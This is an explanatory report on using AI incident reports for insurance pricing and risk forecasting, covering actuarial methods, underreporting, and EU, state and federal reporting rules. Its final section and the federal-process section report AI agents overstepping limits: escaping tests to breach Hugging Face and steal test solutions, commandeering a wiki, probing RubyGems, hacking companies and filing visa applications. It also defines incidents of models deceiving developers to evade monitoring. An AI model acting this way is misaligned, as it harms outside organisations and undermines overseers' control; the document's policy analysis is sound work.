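# AI incident reports as data for pricing and forecasting risk

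## What pricing and forecasting need from incident data

An AI incident report records an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Companies write these reports about their own systems, and volunteers compile them from news stories. Laws in the European Union and some US states also require AI companies to report the most serious incidents to public authorities, or soon will. Insurers want to use incident reports to decide what to charge businesses that build or use AI, and forecasters want to use them to estimate how often AI will cause harm in the coming years. Both need a few quantities that insurers of cars, houses and doctors have long measured but that AI incident reports often leave out.

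### From past losses to a premium

An insurer has to name a price before it knows what the policy will cost. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries (the people who calculate insurance prices), start from what they call the fundamental insurance equation: the premium for a future period should cover the losses and expenses that the insurer expects from those policies, plus its target profit. The expected loss is the part that needs incident data, and it has three factors:

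expected loss = frequency × severity × exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity that could have produced an incident, such as miles driven or hours of use. Frequency is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Severity here means the average loss per incident. In an example from *Credibility* (Mahler and Dean, 2001), 200 cars generate $80,000 in claims in a year, so the loss cost is $400 per car. That could mean twenty claims of $4,000 or two claims of $40,000. The loss cost is the same in both cases, but an insurer should trust it much less if it rests on two claims.

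Loadings turn the loss cost into a price. The textbook chapter *Premium Foundations* gives a simplified formula, per unit of exposure:

premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) / (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

Variable expenses, such as sales commissions, grow with the premium, so they go in the denominator. Suppose the $400 car carries $50 of fixed expenses, commissions take 20% of the premium and the insurer wants 5% as profit. The premium is then 450 / 0.75, or $600. Insurers charge more still when they are unsure of the estimate or fear that losses will occur together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula of this kind for AI agents, systems that act with little or no human oversight. It adds multipliers for the system's design, the sector, and accumulation risk, the chance that one cause, such as a fault in a widely used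 model, produces losses for many policyholders at once.

Exposure is often hard to measure. Insurers of workplace injuries use payroll, and insurers of doctors count physician-years. Car insurers mostly used car-years, although mileage is the better measure, because they had no good way to check mileage before tracking devices. AI insurers face the same problem. Trout and colleagues point out that a firm that occasionally runs a document summariser may have the same revenue as one that runs fleets of autonomous customer-service agents. They prefer to measure usage directly, in calls to the model or in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

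### From counts to a rate

A forecaster does half of this calculation: divide last year's incidents by last year's exposure to get a rate, then multiply by the exposure expected next year. The trouble is that nobody sees all the incidents. Some fraction of them, the reporting share, reaches the database, and so

expected reports = true rate × exposure × reporting share

Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, describe the same structure in health statistics. Events occur at random around a true rate, and each has some probability of being recorded. The counts can only be used to estimate the product of the rate and that probability, so many events with poor reporting look the same as few events with good reporting, and the data always fit the assumption that every event was reported. More years of data do not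 solve this. Explanatory variables can help, but only to a limited extent. In a simulation with 50 data points, Brennan and colleagues could not tell whether the reporting probability rose or fell with the one variable that drove it, however strong they made the effect. Separating the rate from the reporting probability takes information from outside the counts. For AI, the exposure is often unknown too, along with the rate and the reporting probability.

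A legal duty to report does not guarantee that every case is reported, or that the share reported stays constant. Brazil requires notification of every tuberculosis case and has a mature reporting system. Even so, *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) cites World Health Organization estimates that the system detected 91% of cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014. If the actual number of cases had not changed, reported cases would have fallen by about 8% from 2012 to 2013.

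A made-up example shows how much can go wrong when a smaller share of incidents is reported. In year 1, a database receives 40 reports about a type of AI system over 10 million hours of use. In year 2, it receives 90 reports over 15 million hours. The reported rate rises from 4 to 6 per million hours. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about 3% of the time, so something probably changed, and a forecaster might well write that harm is growing by 50% a year.

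But suppose the share of incidents reported rose from 20% to 30%, perhaps because a new law took effect. Then the true rate was 20 incidents per million hours in both years (4 / 0.2 in year 1 and 6 / 0.3 in year 2). At that rate, a customer who will use the system for 100,000 hours, with a mean loss of 50,000 euros per incident, should expect two incidents and losses of 100,000 euros. An insurer who treated the year 1 reports as a complete count would expect 0.4 incidents and losses of 20,000 euros, and would charge about a fifth of the expected loss.

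Other reporting shares fit the same 40 and 90 reports equally well:

| Reporting share, year 1 and year 2 | True rate per million hours, year 1 and year 2 | Customer's expected loss at the year 2 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 4 and 6 | 30,000 euros |
| 20% and 20% | 20 and 30 | 150,000 euros |
| 20% and 30% | 20 and 20 | 100,000 euros |
| 20% and 60% | 20 and 10 | 50,000 euros |

So the true rate may have risen by half, stayed flat or halved, and the expected loss varies by a factor of five.

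The insurer's mistake matters because a company can have good reasons to keep an incident from a regulator or the press and still claim for it on its insurance. The error is smaller if the unreported incidents are mostly small, because the mean loss across all incidents is then below 50,000 euros and the true figure for this customer is below 100,000. Reporting delay, the time between an incident (or its discovery) and its appearance in the data, makes the error larger, because the latest year always looks better than it will once the late reports come in.

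Trout and colleagues ran into these problems with real AI data. They built an index of incidents from press-based records, lawsuits and the disclosures of two AI companies, and an index of usage from user numbers, messages, tokens and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. The decline held in 44 of the 45 variants they made by dropping one or two data series. This is decent evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents, but weaker evidence that AI got safer, because the ratio would have fallen just as much if the true incident rate had stayed constant and the share of incidents reported had dropped by 80%. A drop in reporting that large seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, but Trout and colleagues suspect growing underreporting in the press-based series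 and warn that three annual data points cannot establish a trend. The size of the decline also depends heavily on the measure of exposure. Press-recorded incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell by 91% over the two years, whereas OpenAI's content-moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

### How much data is enough

Even with perfect reporting, incident counts vary by chance. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For an insurer that expects 100 claims a year, the standard deviation is 10, so a count of 90 or 110 would be unsurprising.

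Actuaries have a conventional answer to how many claims make a record good enough to use on its own. They ask for a 90% probability that the observed frequency lies within 5% of the true one. In a normal distribution, which approximates the Poisson well at these sizes, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The required number of claims, n, therefore satisfies

1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, which gives n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

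Mahler and Dean call this the standard for full credibility, and they acknowledge that it involves judgement. An insurer content to be within 10% needs only 271 claims, and one content to be within 30% needs 30. At 4 claims per 100 house-years, a home insurer needs about 27,000 house-years to collect 1,082 claims. The standard covers only the frequency of claims. Claims also differ in size, and where the standard deviation of claim size is twice the mean, an insurer needs 5,410 claims to estimate total cost with the same precision.

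Smaller records still count for something. Credibility, in actuarial work, is the weight that a body of loss data deserves against a prior estimate:

estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate, where Z = √(claims observed / claims needed for full credibility)

*Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (Atkinson, 2019) works through a case with 270 claims, which get a weight of almost exactly one half. The 90 reports from year 2 of the example above would get 29%. The other 71% comes from the prior rate, which the method treats as fully reliable. Atkinson considers this a potentially large flaw, because a prior drawn from a different kind of business can make the estimate worse. A car insurer entering a new region can borrow the rate from the region next door, but it is much less clear what rate an insurer of AI agents should borrow.

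Atkinson also passes on a warning that when actuaries give data low credibility, they mean low statistical weight, not that the data are inaccurate. Data can also earn full weight and still mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analyses 1,901 AI incidents, more than the 1,082 needed for full weight. But these come from databases that rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, and the study has no data on what any incident cost. A larger count reduces random error but does not change the share of incidents that get reported. If that share is 20%, a thousand reports will give a fairly precise estimate of one fifth of the true rate.

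At the other extreme, a record may contain no incidents. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who were announcing complication rates of zero about the rule of three. After n cases without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. This is because, if each case carries probability p, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. An AI system with no serious failure in 30,000 tasks could therefore still fail once in 10,000. If only a fifth of failures reach the record, the limit is five times higher, or one in 2,000. The rule also assumes that cases are independent, so 30,000 runs of one model on nearly the same task give an insurer less evidence than 30,000 independent cases would.

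### When the past predicts the future

A well-measured rate is a good guide to next year only if the process behind it changes slowly. *Premium Foundations* puts the usual period of past experience at three to seven years, which suits houses and cars, but AI systems can change substantially within months. The American Academy of Actuaries reports in *Cyber Data* (2026) that standard pricing models work less well for cyber insurance than for other lines, even for insurers who have sold it for years, because the exposure keeps changing. For example, when a company patches one weakness, attackers move to another.

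Losses also need to be largely independent of one another. If 1,000 policyholders each have a 1% chance per year of losing 100,000 euros, and the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten losses a year, give or take three, and can plan for a bill of about a million euros. If instead a single cause with the same 1% annual chance hits all 1,000 at once, the average annual bill is still a million euros, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 100 million euros in the other. Even complete and accurate records covering ten years would have about a 90% chance of showing no losses.

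*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) checks a fault in a shared AI model against the classical criteria for an insurable risk. The timing of a failure is random enough, and the model companies' own incident histories give some indication of its probability. But the losses are not independent, since every customer of the failed model has a claim at the same moment, and a premium that covered the worst case would be more than anyone would pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats a risk as more insurable the more criteria it meets, however. These criteria include many independent and similar units of exposure, losses with a definite time, place, amount and cause, and a calculable chance of loss.

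### Three uses and three tests

How good the data must be depends on their use. To price common losses, an insurer needs to know how often they occur, not just whether they are becoming more or less frequent, and how severe they are. Severity is easier than frequency to estimate from other kinds of losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that systematic claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist, and uses records of cyber losses to check the size of its assumed losses but not to estimate their frequency. This seems right, because a leaked customer file probably costs about the same whoever leaked it, but the rate at which human employees leak files is weak evidence of the rate for an AI agent.

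Forecasting a trend is less demanding in one respect, because a constant reporting share cancels out of a growth rate. Had the share in the example stayed at 20%, the 50% rise would have been real, and a forecaster could have measured it without knowing the share. But a changing share distorts the measured trend, and new reporting laws are likely to push the share up.

Counting past events hardly helps in estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. Even in ordinary property business, insurers replace the catastrophe losses in their records with a long-run average, often from specialists' models. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are an appealing substitute because they are common enough to count. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter on safety reporting across industries, traces the idea to Heinrich's studies of workplace safety, which suggested about 300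 near misses for every serious accident. If such ratios were stable, one could estimate the number of serious accidents from the number of near misses.

The ratio of deaths to injuries does not look stable. US railroad figures for 1997 to 2000 show 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries among employees, against 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries among contractors, so contractors had about six times as many deaths per injury. Contractors may do more dangerous work or report fewer of their injuries, and nobody can say which without exposure data. Causes can also differ between types of incident. Wright's study of confidential reports from Scottish railways found that technical faults made up 21% of the causes of near misses but only 1% of the causes of unsafe acts, such as a driver breaking a rule. Preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry instead suggest shared causes, so near misses may still be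 informative in some settings. An insurer would have to check this in each new setting.

Any source of incident data should be tested for underreporting and for consistent categories. The first test covers what share of incidents is reported, whether anyone has measured that share, whether it stays stable, and how long reports take to arrive. For the second, two people should file the same event under the same heading of the taxonomy (the set of categories into which a database sorts incidents). The heading should also mean the same thing next year, because a wider definition raises the count just as better reporting would. The American Academy of Actuaries finds no commonly adopted classification even in cyber insurance, so analysts there must standardise the data before they can compare one year with another.

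The last test is whether a record is useful for actuarial models. To pass, it must let an actuary attach an exposure and a loss amount, tell which system was involved and how the customer had set it up, and see whether several losses share a cause. Loss amounts may be the scarcest of these details. Trout and colleagues say that public AI incident databases rarely if ever give the exact cost of an incident.

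## What the AI incident reporting laws require

Legally required AI incident reports could provide a better record than press clippings, because they do not depend on a journalist hearing about an event. The European Union has the broadest reporting duty, in Article 73 of its AI Act. California and New York have narrower laws for developers of the most capable models, and the US federal government began building its own process in October 2026.

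The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which the European Commission published in September 2025, gives the aims of Article 73 as early warning, accountability, quick corrective action and public trust. Insurance pricing is not among them. The Commission also wants to spare authorities a flow of reports that call for no action. Actuaries would prefer many ordinary cases to the few serious ones that can be enough for a regulator.

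### From incident to report in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and Annex III lists these uses. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, and Annex I lists the relevant product laws.

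A provider must report any serious incident. This means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to send the report to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on the market) of the country where the incident occurred.

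The provider must file a report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly an unlawful practice that harms people in several member states. To report on time, the provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

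To decide causation, the Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred, or would probably have occurred, without the incident or malfunction. Indirect causes count, so if software misreads a medical scan and a doctor who relies on it gives the wrong treatment, the software is a cause. The Commission excludes harm from users' own unexpected errors, though an insurer might still have to pay for some of it.

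A provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link to its AI system, but it must report other kinds of harm only once such a link is at least reasonably likely. Reported deaths will therefore probably include a higher share of false alarms than reported injuries, so forecasters should be careful with any ratio of deaths to injuries taken from these reports.

The deadlines also limit reporting delay less than they seem to, because they run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident. A provider that learns in December of an injury in January, and reports it within 15 days, is on time, even though the report is eleven months late for anyone estimating that year's rate. Providers will never learn of some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025),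 which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents.

Deployers are supposed to fill this gap. They must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. This should raise the share of incidents reported, but it will also create duplicates, since two companies may notify authorities of the same event and an incident in three countries goes to three authorities. Somebody will have to match these notices before anyone can count incidents.

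### Harm that ends up in other databases

The exceptions in Article 73 probably affect the number of reported incidents more than the deadlines do. For AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of medical devices, paragraph 10 limits reporting under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because deaths and injuries are already reported to the medical device authorities. A misread scan, which is the Commission's own example of an indirect cause, would therefore normally be missing from the AI record.

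Paragraph 9 makes a similar exception for Annex III systems whose providers have an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law. The draft guidance names the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), the cybersecurity directive NIS2 and the Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms (DORA) as laws that impose such a duty. The guidance applies the exception to all AI systems that help run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 73, providers of these systems would still have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

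The wording of paragraph 9 is narrower than the Commission's reading, since it depends on whether the provider itself is subject to the other rules. A grid operator that builds its own AI meets that condition, but a software firm that sells AI to the operator may not, in which case the firm would still have to report a blackout under Article 73. If the Commission's reading prevails, the two-day deadline for infrastructure will rarely apply.

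Article 73 does not cover cars, aircraft or ships, because they have their own product laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added machinery to this excluded group in July 2026. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including ones that reflect Article 73, and these must apply by August 2028. Article 73 still covers lifts and toys, and their providers may also have to report the same incident under the product law.

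A few invented cases show where reports would go once the rules apply, with the Commission's broader reading of paragraph 9:

| Event | Where the provider reports it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A recruitment tool rejects women on a large scale | National authority under Article 73 | 15 days, or 2 if it is a widespread infringement |
| A high-risk AI component in a lift causes a death | National authority under Article 73, perhaps also under the lift rules | 10 days |
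| Diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies | Authorities for medical devices | Set by the device rules |
| A grid operator's own AI causes a blackout | Authorities under CER and NIS2 | First notice within 24 hours |
| A bank's credit-scoring system has a major IT failure | Financial authorities under DORA | Set by DORA |
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Outside Article 73 | Set by the vehicle rules, if they require a report |

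The AI record is therefore limited to discrimination and other breaches of rights, plus injuries from a fairly small set of products and uses. An insurer interested in bodily injury would have to search the medical device, vehicle and infrastructure databases and work out which events involved AI.

### Few reports before December 2027

The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. They did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, so formally the article already applies.

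Article 73 almost certainly has nothing to apply to yet. The rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and until they apply, there are no high-risk providers to file reports. The amended Article 111 supports this reading. If a high-risk system reached the market before the Chapter III rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. Nearly every system on sale today falls into this group. This is an inference from the text, and a court or the Commission could disagree, but it is hard to see how an authority could enforce Article 73 before December 2027.

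The Act's treatment of older systems will affect the data for years. A provider can keep selling new units of an old model without new duties as long as the design stays the same, and systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If systems covered by the Act accounted for 20% of use in one year and 40% in the next, the number of reports would double even if AI caused harm just as often. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how much of the exposure comes from covered systems.

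The guidance is also late. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue it, but the drafts only came out on 26 September 2025, and consultation ran until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the drafts, and no final version seems to have come out since, so the draft thresholds may still change.

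### What the thresholds do to a count

Article 73 covers breaches of fundamental-rights law without requiring them to be serious. Under the draft guidance, however, a provider should report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods.

If a recruitment tool screens 200,000 applicants and wrongly rejects 3,000 of them because of their sex, its provider files one report. The number of reports therefore measures defective systems rather than people harmed. Insurers of the employers that used the tool could face anywhere from one claim to thousands. If the tool wrongs only one applicant, the provider files no report, even if that applicant wins a discrimination case.

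The Commission's examples are also not fully consistent. Its example of indirect harm is one person who cannot get a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable, which seems to fail the large-scale test. Two careful providers could read the same document and disagree about whether to report an incident, which makes consistent categories less likely.

Whether property damage qualifies depends mainly on whether the damaged item can still serve its purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but the Commission thinks it should also exceed 5% of the purchase price in any case. That minimum is 50 euros for a 1,000-euro laptop and one million euros for a 20-million-euro plant, so a ruined laptop could qualify while a 900,000-euro repair to the plant would not.

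Actuaries can work with records that omit small losses if they know the cut-off. Here the cut-off varies by item and also depends on judgements about cultural significance, people's livelihoods and knock-on effects. An average loss calculated from such reports would mean little without each item's purchase price. The test also suits physical things better than money. The Commission gives no guidance on purely financial losses, such as an AI system paying a fraudulent invoice, although businesses may well want insurance against them.

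Less serious incidents do not enter the record. The Commission lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but providers have to report them only if they lead to serious harm. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the EU definition is based mainly on harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. This helps insurers, since most entries should correspond to a real loss. But it also keeps the record small, and nobody can use it to check whether near misses predict serious accidents.

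If a provider cannot tell within two days whether a disruption to infrastructure is irreversible, the Commission still wants an initial report. Some of these reports will turn out not to describe serious incidents, so the latest figures may need revising down as well as up.

### What a report would tell an actuary

The most useful details for pricing would be exposure, loss amount, system version and the cause of the failure. Article 73 does not require a provider to state how many customers use its system or how often they run it. It does not require a loss amount either, though a provider will often have to estimate the damage to decide whether an incident is reportable.

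Investigators should usually be able to establish which version of a system failed, because a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of such alterations. Investigators would still need separate data on how many customers ran that version.

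Cause is the best covered of the four, since a causal link is a condition for reporting and the provider must investigate. But Article 73 has no standard list of causes. If a fault in an underlying model affects customers of two providers, one provider may describe it as a drop in accuracy and the other as unexpected behaviour, so an insurer worried about accumulation risk would not see the connection.

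A reporting template could cover all of this without changing the Act. Financial firms already use standard templates, with a data glossary and detailed instructions, to report major IT incidents under DORA. For AI incidents in general, Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap.

### The duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission's template for these reports states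 that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The postponement does not affect Article 55, so this is the EU duty that can produce reports now, but its terms are vague. Providers must report "without undue delay", and the article sets no number of days. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The draft guidance refers providers to separate Commission guidelines for a definition, and to Commitment 9 in the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way to show compliance.

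Even so, the model providers' reports may become the more useful EU record for accumulation risk. Thousands of businesses can build on one model, and its provider is best placed to see that their failures have a common cause. The AI Office will also receive the Article 73 reports about many high-risk systems that model developers build on their own models, with exceptions that include regulated products and critical infrastructure. One office that handles both kinds of report is more likely to apply the same categories than 27 national authorities are.

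### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
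- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition of an incident. An earlier version of the New York law would have defined incidents in terms of harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

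Because the two states share a definition, their reports can be pooled once duplicates are removed. But the events are rare. If five developers go a year without one, the reasoning behind the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per developer per year, even with perfect reporting. Pricing the risk would take decades of such data.

The deception clause is the only one that clearly covers near misses. Developers can report only the deception they notice, so better monitoring will produce more reports. A developer that reports none may have a well-behaved model, or its monitoring may be too poor to detect deception.

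These laws also miss most of the exposure. Responding to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) for independent incident reporting that includes open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Many of those tools support finance and business operations, where an insurer would expect to find customers.

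### The federal process since October 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic told the US government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force called disclosure "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*), but it did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. Its statement also did not define an incident.

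A few days later the task force assigned Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, to design a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force has a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would fall in February 2027.

The most precise federal definitions come from a voluntary document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that breach the limits its operator set on the task, or weaken the measures that ensure human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss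 is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. Nobody was hurt and nothing suggests a greater risk of catastrophe, so they would hardly count as a critical safety incident in California or New York. They would hardly count as a serious incident in the EU either. Even under the federal definition, it is unclear whether an analyst should count one incident or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an open problem in the field.

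The federal definition would cause two problems for insurers. First, an action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. So an unauthorised payment is a control incident if the agent made it unprompted, but not if a criminal tricked the agent, even though the customer loses the same amount. Second, NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave common scores to future work. Until common scores exist, an incident rated "severe" at one company may be rated "moderate" at another.

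Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would set up a Commerce Department regulator for advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws, so companies might have to report under both state and federal definitions.

### Who can see the reports

Article 73 does not require incident reports to be published. National authorities pass them to the Commission and, when a report concerns fundamental rights, inform the bodies that protect those rights. The article gives insurers and researchers no access. The Act does require the AI Office to publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding commitments, including the companies' names and any penalties. These decisions will show which companies broke the rules, but incidents can also occur when no rule is broken. The Office may use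 information it collects with its investigative powers only for the purposes of the Act, which presumably rules out giving it to insurers for pricing.

The US federal position is less settled. The practices of NIST, NSA and CISA include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but both are voluntary. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work. The task force told Anthropic that it expected full public transparency about the incidents the company had disclosed. That expectation could become a precedent or remain a one-off.

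One argument for keeping incident reports secret is that a company that expects publication may write less or delay its report. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone who wants to prevent the next incident. Protection from liability might make companies more willing to report. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the task force is urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If agencies do this, reports should become more candid and companies should report a larger share of incidents.

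An insurer could collect incident reports without a public database by asking applicants for copies of everything they have filed, along with their usage figures. Nothing in Article 73 stops a provider from sharing a report it wrote. The insurer could then calculate the rate of reported incidents per unit of usage among its own customers. The sample would be small and would include only incidents that applicants noticed and judged serious enough to report.

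## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into outside organisations' systems without permission, mostly during tests. In almost all of these cases, no law clearly required the company to tell anyone. The cases therefore show how AI incidents come to light when companies largely decide for themselves what to report.

### The breach of Hugging Face

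Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July, an AI agent broke into part of its production systems, and the company's own monitoring detected the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had logged more than 17,000 events and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

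Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which had left an internal test of hacking ability and taken the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. Legal deadlines usually run from the moment a company notices an incident, and outsiders can rarely check when that was.

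OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. In late July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

OpenAI may not have had to report the breach. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois take effect only in 2027, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition that the three states essentially share.

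Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the harms the definition lists. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act also exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

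Under a definition based on harm, whether an escape counts as an incident depends heavily on luck. Two models could escape from the same test in the same way, and only the one that reached something valuable would cause a reportable incident. A count of such reports would therefore reflect both how often models escape and what they happen to reach.

### Cases that outsiders brought to light

Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, and used it as a message board. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*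 (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks.

A week later, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The researchers believed the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI had not reported the wiki case either. The Hugging Face incident seems to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, so Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads "serious incident" rather narrowly.

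These three cases allow a crude check on the share of incidents that are formally reported. People outside OpenAI detected all three, and the AI Office had a formal report on one. Three cases are far too few to estimate the share, since a true value anywhere from about 1% to 91% would fit them, and OpenAI may have had no duty to report the other two. The same comparison would be informative with a hundred cases found by outsiders, as long as those discoveries did not prompt the companies to report.

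Google's Gemini models hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing them. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

Some outside testers publish what they see much sooner. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, said it had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI harms, files the institute's report under a single incident dated 26 July. An analyst could defend counting 19 incidents or one, as with Anthropic's 20 visa applications.

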